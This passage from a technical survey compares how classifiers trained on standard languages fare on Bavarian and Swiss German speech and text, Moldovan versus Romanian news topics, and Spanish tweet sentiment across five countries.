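| Relative gap | 36% | 28% | 19% |
| Baseline | 29.1 | 9.5 | 21.0 |
| Share of the lead that survives | 48% | 68% | 69% |

The topic classifier loses far fewer points on dialect than the intent classifiers do, but it also starts closer to the baseline. It is right on only 54% of the German sentences, and guessing would be right on 21%. Its lead over the baseline shrinks from 33.0 points in German to 22.7 in Swiss German, so it keeps 69% of that lead. On MASSIVE, the lead shrinks from 64.0 points to 30.6, which leaves 48%. On xSID, the classifiers keep 68%, almost the same share as on topics, although the drop in points is more than twice as large.

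For some encoders, the order even reverses. mBERT drops 18.5 points on the xSID intents and 11.6 on topics. Both drops are 22% in relative terms, but it keeps 75% of its lead over the baseline on intents and only 64% on topics. This reversal depends on the baseline, which always answers with the most common intent in the training data, playing music. That intent is rare in xSID, so the baseline scores only 9.5%. The published label counts leave 122 of the 412 xSID commands unlisted. These are presumably questions about the weather, in which case always answering "weather" would score about 30%. Against that stricter baseline, mBERT keeps 66% of its lead on intents, about the same as on topics.

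The only stable result is that performance drops most on the MASSIVE intents. The comparison can't show that topic classification is more robust than intent classification, because all the intent data is in Bavarian and all the topic data is in Swiss German.

The two intent tests differ mainly in their German scores. The classifiers score about the same on Bavarian in both tests, 59.7 and 58.8, but the drop from German is larger on MASSIVE because the German score there is higher. The likely reason for the higher score is the mix of intents. Adding a song to a playlist, booking a restaurant and looking for a film screening make up 90 of the 2,468 training commands and 18 of the 361 in the MASSIVE test, but 114 of the 412 in xSID. A classifier trained on so few examples of an intent will often miss it in any variety.

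A change of dataset can lower accuracy more than a change of dialect does. In *Evaluating Pixel Language Models on Non-Standardized Languages*, classifiers trained on xSID's machine-translated German scored 75% to 79% on the Upper Bavarian xSID commands but 20% to 26% on Bavarian commands from MASSIVE.

### Differences between encoders

Topic classification scores drop from German to Swiss German by between 7.9 points for mDeBERTa and 12.0 for the smaller XLM-R. The larger XLM-R scores highest in both varieties, with 58.3 in German and 48.7 in Swiss German. With 396 test sentences, a score near 50% has a margin of about 5 points either way, so most of the differences between encoders could be due to chance. The average drop of 10 points is more reliable, since the German and dialect sentences have the same content.

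Pre-training on Bavarian Wikipedia probably helps mBERT, but only modestly. mBERT leads on the Bavarian xSID commands with 65.0, six points ahead of the next encoder, and comes last on Swiss German topics with 41.2, as one would expect if the Bavarian text had helped. On the Bavarian MASSIVE commands, however, it is only half a point ahead of the smaller XLM-R, and in xSID it still scores 18.5 points lower on Bavarian than on German.

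Training on labelled Bavarian text for other tasks, such as recognising names, also brings a modest gain. Krückl, Blaschke and Plank report that their best approach, which adds this training, raised intent accuracy by 5.1 points, according to an abstract on the Munich Center for Machine Learning website.

### What dialect training data would add

Blaschke and colleagues did not train any models on dialect, so their figures show how much scores drop from standard German to dialect, but not how far they fall short of the scores of models trained on dialect. The pixel study did train on dialect, using sentences from SwissDial. It tested three models, two versions of German BERT and one that reads text as an image, on the written dialect of Basel. They scored between 26% and 40% after training on German alone, and between 58% and 64% after training on all eight Swiss dialects, a difference of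 at least 18 points.

Two things may inflate it. Training on eight dialects provides about eight times as many examples. Also, *Spaiche* (2023), a study of Swiss German speech recognition, warns that most SwissDial sentences recur in every dialect, so a careless random split can put a test sentence into the training data in another dialect's spelling.

Training on a single dialect avoids the first problem. Models trained only on the Grisons sentences scored between 44% and 51% on Basel, higher than any model trained only on German. Swiss dialects apparently share enough spellings and words that training on one helps a classifier with another. The test included sentences that Blaschke and colleagues excluded, so the two studies' scores are not comparable.

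The pixel model scored more than 20 points higher than German BERT on Swiss German intents but mostly scored lower on topics. Topics are hard to classify even in Standard German, where the models get only about half of them right. A model that can handle misspelled words still has to identify the topic of a sentence about interest rates or cattle.

### Whisper as a translator

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, does not offer Swiss German as a language, so Blaschke and colleagues set its output to German. Dolev and colleagues tested the largest version on SwissDial and other recordings and found that it writes Swiss German speech as Standard German, in effect translating it. For instance, it correctly replaces the false friend "lässig" with "toll" (great).

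The word error rate shows this. It is the number of words that a transcript adds, omits or gets wrong, divided by the number of words in a reference text. On the topic test, Whisper large-v3 has an error rate of 75% against the dialect text that the speaker was reading, and 24% against the German sentence from which the speaker had translated it.

The four text encoders, still trained only on German, average 52.7 on these transcripts, compared with 43.7 on the written dialect and 54.0 on the German originals. Transcription recovers 9 of the 10.3 points lost on the written dialect, and the remaining difference is well within chance. The larger XLM-R scores 48.7 on the written dialect, 56.8 on the transcripts and 58.3 on the German originals.

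The next table gives the scores by dialect. Dolev and colleagues measured the word error rates on the 500 sentences per dialect closest to the German wording, so those rates come from easier material than the topic test.

| Dialect | Topics, written | Topics, transcribed by Whisper large-v3 | Whisper's word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel | 46.4 | 53.0 | 21% |
| Grisons | 46.3 | 54.1 | 17% |
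| St. Gallen | 45.6 | 52.4 | 21% |
| Zurich | 44.9 | 52.5 | 23% |
| Valais | 42.7 | 50.8 | 30% |
| Aargau | 41.9 | 52.6 | 27% |
| Lucerne | 41.8 | 53.0 | 28% |
| Bern | 40.0 | 53.5 | 21% |

On written text, Bern has the lowest score, 6.4 points below Basel, which has the highest. On transcribed speech, Bern is second best and the range is only 3.3 points. The Bernese writer often put a "u" where German has an "l" to match the dialect's pronunciation, as in "Hiuf" for "Hilfe" (help) and "Siegerfium" for "Siegerfilm" (winning film). Such spellings cause problems for a tokenizer but not for a speech recogniser that can handle the accent. However, with only one person per dialect, these scores can't separate the difficulty of a dialect from one writer's spelling habits.

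Whisper's transcription errors have little effect on topic classification. Whisper makes almost as many errors on the Lucerne and Aargau dialects as on the Valais dialect, yet the classifiers do as well on Lucerne and Aargau as on the other dialects.

### Form and content

The speakers read aloud sentences they had written, so the written and spoken versions contain the same words. Whisper changes the form of these sentences but, apart from its mistakes, keeps their content, and nearly all of the loss disappears. The classifiers had therefore learned enough about the topics from their German examples but could not handle the dialect. Because Whisper replaces dialect words and grammar along with the spelling, the experiment can't show how much of the loss each of these causes.

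Results from other speech recognisers confirm that the German wording is what matters. One version of the speech model XLS-R was fine-tuned to transcribe German, and it assigns letters to sounds without a language model to suggest plausible words. Its transcripts of Swiss German have an error rate of 83% against both the German and the dialect text, so they are close to neither. The classifiers score 32.1 on them, about 12 points worse than on the written dialect.

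Blaschke and colleagues compared nine recognisers in this way. Recognisers with lower error rates against the German sentences produced more useful transcripts, with correlations between −0.96 and −0.99 depending on the text encoder. The correlations were weaker for error rates against the dialect sentences, at −0.65 to −0.73. A transcript that faithfully recorded the dialect would be of little use to a classifier trained on German.

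Whisper may do well because it was trained on Swiss German. Its documentation doesn't mention the dialect, but Dolev and colleagues found that one transcript ended with "Untertitel von" (subtitles by) and a person's name, which they trace to subtitles in the training data. Swiss television subtitles dialect speech in Standard German, so a model trained on such programmes would learn to translate the dialect into Standard German. If Whisper was trained on them, the transcription step supplies the exposure to dialect that the text encoders lack, and the 52.7 does not come from training on Standard German alone.

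### Why Bavarian is better left untranscribed

Transcription helps much less with Bavarian. The table compares the setups on the xSID commands and, where recordings exist, on the topics.

| Setup | Intents, German | Intents, Bavarian | Topics, German | Topics, Swiss German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only, average of four encoders | 81.8 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 43.7 |
| Whisper large-v3 transcripts, same four encoders | 80.8 | 61.4 | no recordings | 52.7 |
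| Speech-only, Whisper large-v3 encoder | 82.7 | 72.5 | no recordings | not possible |

Whisper's transcripts raise the Bavarian score by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance with only 412 commands. The score remains 19 points below the German one because Whisper often fails to turn Bavarian into German. A German speaker familiar with the dialect checked 125 transcripts from each language and found that Whisper large-v3 had preserved the meaning in 84% of the German ones and 20% of the Bavarian ones. A word that indicates the intent remained in 57% of the Bavarian transcripts, and the classifiers got 60% of them right. "Zoag alle Wegga" (show all alarms; in German, "Zeige alle Wecker") came out as "Zwerg-Olewecke", which begins with the German word for "dwarf" and is otherwise meaningless.

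In the speech-only setup, Whisper's encoder, the half of the model that processes sound, passes its vectors straight to the classifier without first transcribing the speech. Accuracy on Bavarian rises to 72.5, which is 14 points above the average for written Bavarian. On German, the same classifier is only a point above the text average on xSID and nearly 2 below it on MASSIVE, so the gain is specific to the dialect.

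XLS-R shows the effect most clearly because the same network can either transcribe speech or supply vectors directly to a classifier. With the version that transcribes German, the score on Bavarian commands was 48.1 when its transcripts went to the text encoders and 66.0 when its vectors went directly to a classifier. On German commands, the choice made no difference.

Blaschke and colleagues suggest that speech models have an advantage because their input is continuous. Earlier research found that such models give similar sounds similar vectors, and Bavarian differs from German mostly in sound. "Wegga" sounds close to "Wecker", so a speech encoder can give the two words similar vectors. A tokenizer doesn't preserve this kind of similarity, as its treatment of "sonnig" and "sunnig" showed. Transcription also loses it when the recogniser writes down a wrong word.

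Model size doesn't explain the result. Whisper small has 87 million encoder parameters, not counting the table of word vectors, and three of the text encoders have 85 or 86 million. Whisper small scored 80.3 on German, within their range of 78.6 to 83.5, but 69.2 on Bavarian, where they scored 54.4 to 65.0.

Speech models that had never learned to transcribe, however, averaged 55.4 on Bavarian, less than the text encoders. Fine-tuning XLS-R to transcribe German raised its speech-only score on Bavarian from 54.3 to 66.0, although the fine-tuned model still transcribes Bavarian very badly. Learning to transcribe German presumably teaches a model which differences in sound distinguish words.

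### How far the results reach

One person recorded all the Bavarian commands, and one person per dialect recorded the Swiss German sentences, so a different speaker or village could change the scores. SwissDial has no German recordings, so Blaschke and colleagues could neither train a speech-only topic classifier nor measure how much transcription lowers topic classification scores in German. On the German xSID commands, transcription by Whisper large-v3 lowered the score by one point.

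All the text classifiers are encoders. The researchers left out generative models because nobody outside the companies that make them knows which labelled examples they were trained on, so a difference between two of them might come from their training data rather than from the use of text or speech. A large generative model may well handle written Swiss German better than XLM-R, which would leave less room for transcription to improve the results.

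The cascaded classifiers also learned from clean text but then labelled transcripts that contained errors. For six combinations of recogniser and encoder, the researchers trained the classifiers on transcripts instead. mDeBERTa gained 9 points on Bavarian with the smallest Whisper model and lost 10 on German with the largest. The speech-only setup stayed ahead on Bavarian in nearly every case.

Better speech recognisers might close the gap, but training them on dialect has had mixed results. *Versteasch du mi?* cites a project that cut Whisper's word error rate from 56% to 12% by fine-tuning. In *Spaiche*, fine-tuning made a medium-sized Whisper worse at Swiss German, apparently because the model lost some of what it had learned before.

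The biggest open question is whether these results hold for ordinary speech, since everyone in these recordings read prepared sentences in a quiet room. Dolev and colleagues also tested Whisper large-v3 on acted interviews with psychiatric patients, in which people spoke freely in Swiss German. The word error rate was 37% on short clips, compared with 23% on SwissDial, though 28 German speakers rated the transcripts 4.4 out of 5 for preserving the meaning.

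In four of the 16 interview transcripts, Whisper inserted a sentence that nobody had said. It also dropped small words such as "halt" and "einfach", which convey attitude more than fact, and once turned "etwas Kleines" (something small) into "etwas Riesiges" (something huge). These errors are unlikely to change the topic of a news sentence, but they could mislead a classifier that looks for opinions. Another speaker said she had got up at a quarter past six, and Whisper wrote 4.15. With the same error in a request for an alarm, an assistant could recognise the request correctly but set the alarm two hours early.

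## News topics in Romania and the Republic of Moldova

News from Bucharest and Chișinău shares a written standard, so if a topic classifier trained on news from one country does worse on news from the other, the likely causes are differences in vocabulary, subject matter and editorial habits. Written Swiss German, by contrast, differs from Standard German in almost every word.

Nearly all the experiments use *MOROCO*, the "Moldavian and Romanian Dialectal Corpus" (Butnaru and Ionescu, 2019). It contains 33,564 texts from the five most popular news sites in each country, 18,161 from Romania and 15,403 from Moldova. Texts from .ro sites are labelled Romanian and those from .md sites Moldavian. Each text also has one of six topics: culture, finance, politics, science, sports or tech. Finance and politics are the most common in both countries. The Moldovan part has 5,154 texts on politics but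 only 877 on science. The texts average 309 tokens.

Butnaru and Ionescu replaced the names of people, places and organisations with a placeholder. Otherwise a classifier could recognise Moldovan news by its town names, or a sports report by a footballer's name, without learning anything about language or topic.

### One written language with two names

Linguists divide Romanian into dialects mainly by sound, and only marginally by grammar and vocabulary. The Moldavian dialect extends into north-eastern Romania, and some linguists see no reason to treat the state border as a dialect border. MOROCO labels articles by where the news site is based, whatever dialect the writer speaks. A journalist from Iași, in north-eastern Romania, probably sounds more like a colleague in Chișinău than like one in Bucharest, but her articles for a Romanian site are labelled Romanian. Below, "Moldovan" means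 "from a Moldovan news site".

The name of the language is a political question in Moldova. The constitution called it Moldovan, but the Declaration of Independence called it Romanian. About ten years before the law changed, the Constitutional Court ruled that the Declaration prevails, according to ConstitutionNet's *Unpacking Moldova's Language Amendment*. On 16 March 2023 parliament passed a law to implement that ruling, with 58 of 101 votes. The law came into force on 24 March, and "Romanian language" has since replaced "Moldovan language" in all Moldovan legislation, as Moldpres' *Moldovan official journal roundup for today* (2023) reports. Communist and Socialist members protested with banners. *Moldovan Parliament Approves Final Reading Of Romanian Language Bill* quotes one that read "The Moldovan language is the mother, the Romanian language is the daughter."

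Many citizens still use the old name, Moldovan. In the National Bureau of Statistics of Moldova's *Preliminary results of the 2024 Population and Housing Census*, 49.2% of those who declared a mother tongue called it Moldovan, while 31.3% called it Romanian, up from 23.2% ten years earlier.

### Four scores and two ways to compare them

Butnaru and Ionescu's best classifier is not an encoder and has no pre-training. It compares texts by the six-character strings they contain, spaces included. The similarity of two texts x and y is

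k(x, y) = Σ in_s(x) · in_s(y),

where the sum runs over every possible string s of six characters, and in_s(x) is 1 if s occurs in x and 0 if it does not. In other words, k counts the distinct strings that the two texts share. A method called kernel ridge regression then gives each string a weight for each topic and penalises large weights, so that the classifier does not rely on accidents of the training data. A new article gets the topic for which its strings have the highest total.

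They trained this classifier on each country's news separately and tested it on both. The table gives the accuracy.

| Trained on | Tested on Moldovan news | Tested on Romanian news |
|---|---|---|
| Moldovan news | 92.68 | 68.21 |
| Romanian news | 82.31 | 74.98 |

The classifier trained on Moldovan news scores 92.68 on Moldovan news and 68.21 on Romanian news, a drop of 24.5 points. The classifier trained on Romanian news scores 74.98 on Romanian news and 82.31 on Moldovan news, a gain of 7.3 points. The Romanian test is harder, and even the classifier trained on Romanian news gets a quarter of it wrong. These differences in score therefore don't measure how far apart the two varieties are, since that distance can't be large in one direction and negative in the other.

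Each column compares two classifiers on the same test set, so the difference between their scores measures the loss from training on the other country's news. On Romanian news, the Moldovan-trained classifier scores 6.8 points lower than the Romanian-trained one (68.21 against 74.98). On Moldovan news, the Romanian-trained classifier scores 10.4 points lower than the Moldovan-trained one (82.31 against 92.68). Both losses are moderate. The test sets have roughly 3,200 Romanian and 2,700 Moldovan texts, which gives each difference a margin of about 2 points, so neither is due to chance.

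The two home scores differ by 92.68 − 74.98 = 17.7 points. The drop of 24.5 points is larger than its shortfall of 6.8 by that amount, and the drop of −7.3 is smaller than its shortfall of 10.4 by the same amount. The difficulty of the Romanian test inflates the first drop and makes the second negative. Averaging the two directions removes this effect, and the mean drop and mean shortfall are both 8.6 points.

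The drop looks even less trustworthy when measured with macro F1. A topic's F1 score combines the share of articles assigned to that topic that belong there with the share of the topic's articles that the classifier finds. Macro F1 averages these scores over the six topics, so the few science articles count as much as the many on politics. The Romanian-trained classifier has a macro F1 of 78.76 on Romanian news and 75.47 on Moldovan news, a drop of 3.3 points instead of minus 7.3. It does well on the common Moldovan topics and badly on some rare ones. The shortfalls stay positive under macro F1, growing to 11.2 points on Romanian news and 15.1 on Moldovan news.

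Most of the ability to recognise topics carries over from Romanian to Moldovan news. Always answering "politics" would be right on about a third of the Moldovan articles, and the Romanian-trained classifier's lead over that baseline is 82% as large as the Moldovan-trained classifier's.

The shortfall also includes the effects of other differences between the two training sets, such as news sites, events and house styles. The topics probably come from the sites' own sections, so the line between finance and politics may differ too. Names account for only a small part of the shortfall. Leaving them in the texts raised all four scores by 0.3 to 1.1 points and left shortfalls of 7.3 and 10.7 points, hardly more than without them. The names the classifier relied on included Igor Dodon, then president of Moldova, for politics and the Romanian tennis player Simona Halep for sports.

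### What encoders add

Masala, Ruseti and Dascalu (2020), in *RoBERT*, repeated the four combinations with encoders. They compared mBERT, XLM-R and another Romanian BERT with RoBERT (unrelated to RoBERTa), a BERT that they pre-trained in three sizes on about two billion words of Romanian. The table gives macro F1, with the string-kernel classifier for comparison.

| Classifier | Romanian test, trained on Romanian | Romanian test, trained on Moldovan | Shortfall | Moldovan test, trained on Moldovan | Moldovan test, trained on Romanian | Shortfall |
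|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| String kernels | 78.76 | 67.59 | 11.17 | 90.57 | 75.47 | 15.10 |
| mBERT | 82.11 | 68.95 | 13.16 | 91.66 | 78.59 | 13.07 |
| XLM-R | 82.50 | 70.57 | 11.93 | 91.63 | 80.81 | 10.82 |
| Other Romanian BERT | 82.77 | 69.90 | 12.87 | 91.45 | 78.08 | 13.37 |
| RoBERT, base | 82.93 | 68.80 | 14.13 | 93.40 | 82.37 | 11.03 |
| RoBERT, large | 83.24 | 69.50 | 13.74 | 93.26 | 83.26 | 10.00 |

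The encoders score higher than the string kernels in every column, but they lose almost as much when trained on news from the other country. Averaged over the two tests, the loss is 13.1 points for the string kernels and between 11.4 and 13.1 for the encoders. On the Romanian test alone, every encoder loses slightly more than the string kernels.

The encoders did not narrow the shortfall, which is some evidence that the language is not the main obstacle. An encoder trained on billions of words should handle an unfamiliar synonym much better than a classifier that uses only the strings in its training articles, so the encoders should have narrowed the shortfall if synonyms caused most of it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because nobody knows how much Moldovan news was in the Romanian encoders' training data.

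Masala and colleagues give one score per model without confidence intervals, so a difference of a point or two between encoders means little. A classifier's score on the dialect it was trained on is also a poor guide to its score on the other dialect. Among the classifiers trained on Moldovan news, the large RoBERT scored highest on the Moldovan validation set, with 94.82, more than two points above XLM-R, but XLM-R scored higher on Romanian news.

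Srivastava and Chiang fine-tuned a version of the other Romanian BERT that ignores capital letters on the Romanian half of MOROCO. Over five runs it averaged 77.7% on Romanian news and 85.7% on Moldovan news, 8.0 points higher. On their own, these results could suggest that Moldovan articles pose no problem, but Srivastava and Chiang trained no model on Moldovan news, so they can't show whether such a model would do better on those articles.

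Găman and Ionescu (2020) tested a Romanian BERT on Moldovan news in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Machine Learning in Moldavian versus Romanian Dialect Identification*. The model classified articles by topic with 84.6% accuracy after training on Romanian articles and 92.7% after training on Moldovan ones, a difference of 8.1 points.

### Noise with nothing to repair

Training on misspelled copies of the data helped a lot with Swiss German commands but did not help with Moldovan news. Srivastava and Chiang tried the same eight noise settings, and all eight lowered the average score on Moldovan articles, by 0.8 to 5.7 points. All eight also made the results vary more across the five runs, with intervals of up to ±4.5 points, compared with ±0.8 without noise. On Romanian articles, the best setting gained 0.2 points.

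Training with noise prepares a classifier for familiar words broken into unfamiliar pieces, but Moldovan news contains few of those. Of the distinct tokens in the Moldovan test articles, 97.3% also occur in the Romanian training articles, compared with 84.7% for Swiss German and the German commands. The Moldovan tokens missing from the Romanian articles average 6.3 letters, the longest average of any pair in the study.

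However, the 97.3% partly reflects the amount of text. The Romanian half of the training set has about 11,750 articles, or some 3.6 million tokens at the corpus average, and the encoder's list has only about 50,000 pieces, so nearly every piece appears somewhere. The Romanian test articles reach 100%, whereas German test commands reach only 92.5% with German training commands. Part of the difference between Moldovan and Swiss German therefore comes from the size of the training sets, which contain millions of words of news for Romanian but only 10,000 short commands for German.

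### Why the country shows and the topic survives

Although Romania and Moldova share a standard language, classifiers can identify which country a news article comes from. With names removed, Butnaru and Ionescu's string kernels did so with 94.13% accuracy, compared with 54% for always answering "Romania". Masala and colleagues' base-sized RoBERT reached a macro F1 of 97.24, and Avram, Catrina and colleagues (2021) report 96.36% accuracy in *Distilling the Knowledge of Romanian BERTs Using Multiple Teachers*.

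One clue to where an article comes from is how it spells a vowel that Romanian can write as "î" or "â". Inside a word, Romanian sites use "â", as in "când" (when) and "până" (until), while many texts on Moldovan sites have "cînd" and "pînă". Words like these occur in almost any article.

Word choice is another clue. Moldovan writers often call a tennis player a "tenismen", while Romanian writers prefer "jucător de tenis". Găman and Ionescu found more such pairs by highlighting the characters on which a neural network bases its decision. Romanian articles tend to use "companie" for a company and "partid" for a political party, while Moldovan articles often use "întreprindere" and "formațiune". Romanian writers say a firm "entered" bankruptcy ("a intrat"), and Moldovan writers say a firm "arrived at" bankruptcy ("a ajuns"). Readers in both countries understand all of these words and differ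 only in which they would use. Găman and Ionescu speak Romanian but had not known about many of the pairs.

The length of the articles also makes them easier to classify. If, for illustration, one word in 50 carried a clue, a 25-word sentence would contain none 60% of the time, but a 309-word article would contain none only 0.2% of the time. Butnaru and Ionescu's earlier classifiers, built on the same kind of string kernels, told four Swiss German dialects apart with 66% accuracy, but from texts averaging eight tokens, so the 94% for Romanian doesn't mean that its varieties differ more. *MoRoVoc* (2025), which presents 88,192 audio clips from the two countries, reports 78.21% accuracy, although speech should reveal the dialect better than writing because the differences are mostly in sound. The lower accuracy may be due to the clips' length, which averages less than four seconds.

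These clues make the dialects easy to tell apart but do little harm to a topic classifier, because most of them are unrelated to topic. In the string-kernel classifier, an article's score for "sports" is the sum of the weights of its strings. "Când" is about as common in sports reports as in finance reports, so its strings have weights near zero for both. When a Moldovan article has "cînd" instead, the Romanian-trained classifier has no weight for the new strings, and missing the old ones barely changes the scores. Words that indicate topics, such as "fotbal" (football), "muzică" (music) and "planeta" (the planet), are the same in both countries.

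Dialect differences hurt topic classification when the same word signals both topic and dialect. "Companie" is among the strongest signs of a tech article, but Moldovan writers often use another word instead. The word for the Earth, a sign of science news, is spelled "Pământ" in Romania and "Pămînt" in Moldova. Other words usually make up for such a loss in a long article, but a single sentence may have no other words that indicate its topic.

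### Single sentences, tweets and ten native speakers

Găman and Ionescu tested this by keeping only the first sentence of every article, in training and in testing. They report accuracy and macro F1, but some of the accuracies are hard to believe. One recurrent network has 94% accuracy on Moldovan news but a macro F1 of 75. The software may have counted each of the six topics as a separate yes-or-no question, in which case answering "no" to all six would score 83%. The table therefore uses macro F1 and gives the shortfalls in points.

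| Classifier | Text | Shortfall on Romanian news | Shortfall on Moldovan news |
|---|---|---|---|
| String kernels | Whole article | 8.9 | 14.2 |
| Romanian BERT | Whole article | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| String kernels | First sentence | 14.3 | 21.1 |
| Romanian BERT | First sentence | 7.1 | 13.5 |

With whole articles, pre-training makes little difference to the shortfall, much as in Masala and colleagues' results. With single sentences, the string kernels' shortfall grows by 5 to 7 points, while BERT's hardly changes on average. This is probably because BERT learned in pre-training that an "întreprindere" is a kind of "companie", which helps only when the sentence offers no other evidence of its topic. BERT achieves this although its input is limited to 128 tokens, well under half of an average article.

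The two researchers also combined 13 classifiers in an ensemble, using a further model that learned how much weight to give each one. On whole articles from the other country, the ensemble improved on BERT alone, raising macro F1 from 71.6 to 72.7 when trained on Moldovan news and from 80.2 to 83.3 when trained on Romanian news. On single sentences, BERT alone was slightly better.

Găman and Ionescu then tested whether the classifiers that identify the country had learned more than the habits of ten news sites. MOROCO's training and test articles come from the same sites, so a classifier could succeed by recognising an editor's phrasing. Some highlighted passages were about events rather than language, such as the protest against the Romanian government on 10 August 2018. For a stricter test, they collected 5,022 tweets from the two countries, from a different period, and applied classifiers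 trained on first sentences of news. Romanian BERT's accuracy fell from 86.4% on news sentences to 66.1% on tweets. On the tweets, the string kernels reached 68.3% and the ensemble 70.0%, against 50% for guessing. Some of what the classifiers learned therefore applies beyond the ten sites, but much of their success on news probably doesn't. The tweets have no topic labels, so they can't be used to test whether topic classification transfers as well.

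Ten volunteers, nine of them native speakers of Romanian and one of Moldavian, labelled the first sentences of 120 news articles by country and topic. They averaged 53.2% on country, barely better than chance, and the best got 58.3%. All ten labelled a Moldovan sentence about smart trousers with artificial muscles as Romanian. Găman and Ionescu compare these results with the classifiers' scores on tweets, but the volunteers read news sentences, on which BERT gets 86.4%, so the gap between people and classifiers is wider than that comparison suggests. The volunteers had no labelled examples to learn from, whereas BERT had thousands, so people might well improve with practice.

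The volunteers did much better on topics, averaging 70.4% with a macro F1 of 70.2. BERT's macro F1 on single sentences from the other country was 60.7 when it was trained on Moldovan news and 71.2 when it was trained on Romanian news. The volunteers could hardly tell the countries apart, so the variety can't explain their mistakes. They mostly confused finance with politics and science with tech. For example, eight of the ten chose politics for a sentence labeled finance, which reports the governing coalition's statement that fuel did not become cheaper when excise duties fell. An editor in Chișinău and one in Bucharest could easily file such a story under different headings. A classifier trained on one editor's choices would then lose points on the other's, even if every word had appeared in its training data.

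## Sentiment in tweets from five Spanish-speaking countries

Labelling tweets as positive, negative or neutral leaves more room for judgement than sorting news by topic. A tweet like "Monday again" could be a complaint or a plain fact. Tweets from different countries can therefore differ in how people labelled them as well as in their Spanish. The one striking failure in this section, on tweets from Peru, probably has more to do with the labels than with the language.

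The tweets come from TASS, a yearly competition in Spanish sentiment analysis that began in 2012. *Overview of TASS 2020* (García-Vega, Díaz-Galiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the edition that most later work uses. That edition has tweets from Spain, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, about 14,500 in all according to *RoBERTuito* (2021). Until 2019, TASS used four labels: positive, negative, neutral (undecided) and none (no sentiment). The organisers merged the last two for 2020, leaving three.

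García-Vega and colleagues don't say who labelled the tweets or how common each label is in each country. Luque (2019), in *Atalaya at TASS 2019*, published a full count of his classifier's right and wrong answers on 581 tweets from Spain, which gives a rough breakdown for that country. Of these tweets, 266 are negative (46%), 168 positive (29%) and 147 neutral or without sentiment (25%). A classifier that always answered "negative" would be right 46% of the time.

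### From Spain to Latin America

Srivastava and Chiang fine-tuned BETO, a Spanish BERT, on 1,126 tweets from Spain and tested it on tweets from all five countries. They chose Spain as the home variety because much of BETO's pre-training text came from European sources. That text consisted of Wikipedia and OPUS, a collection of translated documents (*Sentiment Analysis of Spanish Political Party Tweets Using Pre-trained Language Models*, 2024), so BETO had learned little of the language of tweets from any country.

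The table gives the average of five runs without noise. The overlap is the share of distinct test tokens that also occur in the Spanish training tweets.

| Test tweets from | Score | Interval over five runs | Drop | Lexical overlap | Average length of unseen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 66.9 | ±2.2 | | 62.8% | 5.9 |
| Mexico | 66.6 | ±2.3 | 0.3 | 61.5% | 5.9 |
| Uruguay | 64.4 | ±1.9 | 2.5 | 61.2% | 5.8 |
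| Costa Rica | 62.6 | ±1.9 | 4.3 | 63.0% | 6.0 |
| Peru | 49.6 | ±3.0 | 17.3 | 60.7% | 6.0 |

Srivastava and Chiang don't name the metric for these scores, but it is probably accuracy, which is what they call their scores on voice commands.

Each test set has close to 1,000 tweets, so the difference between two countries has a margin of error of about 4 points. The drops for Mexico and Uruguay could be chance, and the drop for Costa Rica is about the size of the margin. The drop for Peru is four times the margin.

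Luque's results show how much a classifier gains from local examples, which the figures above can't show because they come from training without Latin American tweets. The 2019 competition had one task in which teams trained on tweets from the test country, and another in which they trained only on tweets from the other four countries. Luque entered both with a fairly simple classifier, a logistic regression that combined counts of words and letter sequences with word vectors learned from about 90 million tweets. The table shows his accuracy on the official test, with four labels. The last column gives the shortfall from training on other countries' tweets, measured on the development tweets he used to tune his settings.

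| Country | Trained on the same country | Trained on the other four | Shortfall, test | Shortfall, development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 60.67 | 61.55 | −0.88 | 0.69 |
| Mexico | 68.87 | 68.13 | 0.74 | 2.75 |
| Uruguay | 60.64 | 61.20 | −0.56 | 1.02 |
| Costa Rica | 57.20 | 57.12 | 0.08 | 3.59 |
| Peru | 45.36 | 54.64 | −9.28 | 9.44 |

For every country except Peru, a classifier trained without any tweets from that country did as well on the official test as one trained only on tweets from there. The first classifier probably had about four times as many examples, so the result shows that more tweets from elsewhere make up for the lack of local ones, not that origin is irrelevant.

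A much larger experiment by Tellez, Moctezuma and colleagues (2021), in *Regionalized models for Spanish language variations based on Twitter*, had similar results. They removed one of 15 emojis from each tweet, then trained one classifier per country and one on all countries together to guess the missing emoji. The local classifier did best in only 7 of 22 countries. On Peruvian tweets, the Mexican classifier came first and the Peruvian one ninth. Mexico supplied about 68,000 training tweets and Peru about 8,000, which probably explains most of this. The amount of data doesn't explain everything, though, since Uruguay's classifier did best on Uruguayan tweets with only about 9,000 training tweets. The choice of classifier also made little difference, as the best and worst were 4 points apart for Peru and only 1 point apart for Spain.

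In 2020 the organisers replaced the task of training on tweets from other countries with a mixed test. It held the 300 hardest tweets from each of the five countries, those that most teams had got wrong the year before. The winning score was 49.8, against 63 to 67 on the single-country tests. García-Vega and colleagues conclude that the systems are robust, with no significant variation between the two kinds of test. The reported scores don't support this, but they don't show that the systems are weak on mixed varieties either, because the organisers chose the tweets for being hard.

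### Same spelling, different words and tones

Written Spanish is easy to understand across borders and differs mostly in vocabulary and a few points of grammar. Corn on the cob is "elote" in Mexico, "choclo" in most of South America and "mazorca" in Spain, hence the title of *Elote, Choclo and Mazorca* (España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño, 2024). A car is a "coche" in Spain and a "carro" in many Latin American countries, and *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) covers 934 such vocabulary items. The clearest grammatical difference is in how people address each other. Spaniards address a group of friends as "vosotros" and Latin Americans use "ustedes", while an Uruguayan tells a friend "vos tenés" (you have) where a Spaniard says "tú tienes".

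Differences in pronouns and in words for things like corn should matter little to a sentiment classifier, since these words are neither positive nor negative. Words that look the same but differ in tone between countries are a more serious problem, and *Overcoming Transformer Fine-Tuning process to improve Twitter Sentiment Analysis for Spanish Dialects* (2020) gives them as the reason the task is hard. "Coger" is an everyday verb for "take" in Spain and a vulgar word for sex in Mexico and Uruguay. "Pendejo" means an idiot in Mexico, but in Peru it can mean someone sly, sometimes with a hint of admiration. "Piña" is a pineapple in Spain, but in Peru it is also slang for unlucky, so a classifier trained on tweets from Spain would miss the negative meaning of "qué piña" in a Peruvian tweet.

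The overlap measure can't detect these cases, because it counts "piña" as shared if it occurs in both sets of tweets, whatever it means in each. So the small differences in the table don't rule out that Peruvian slang confused the classifier.

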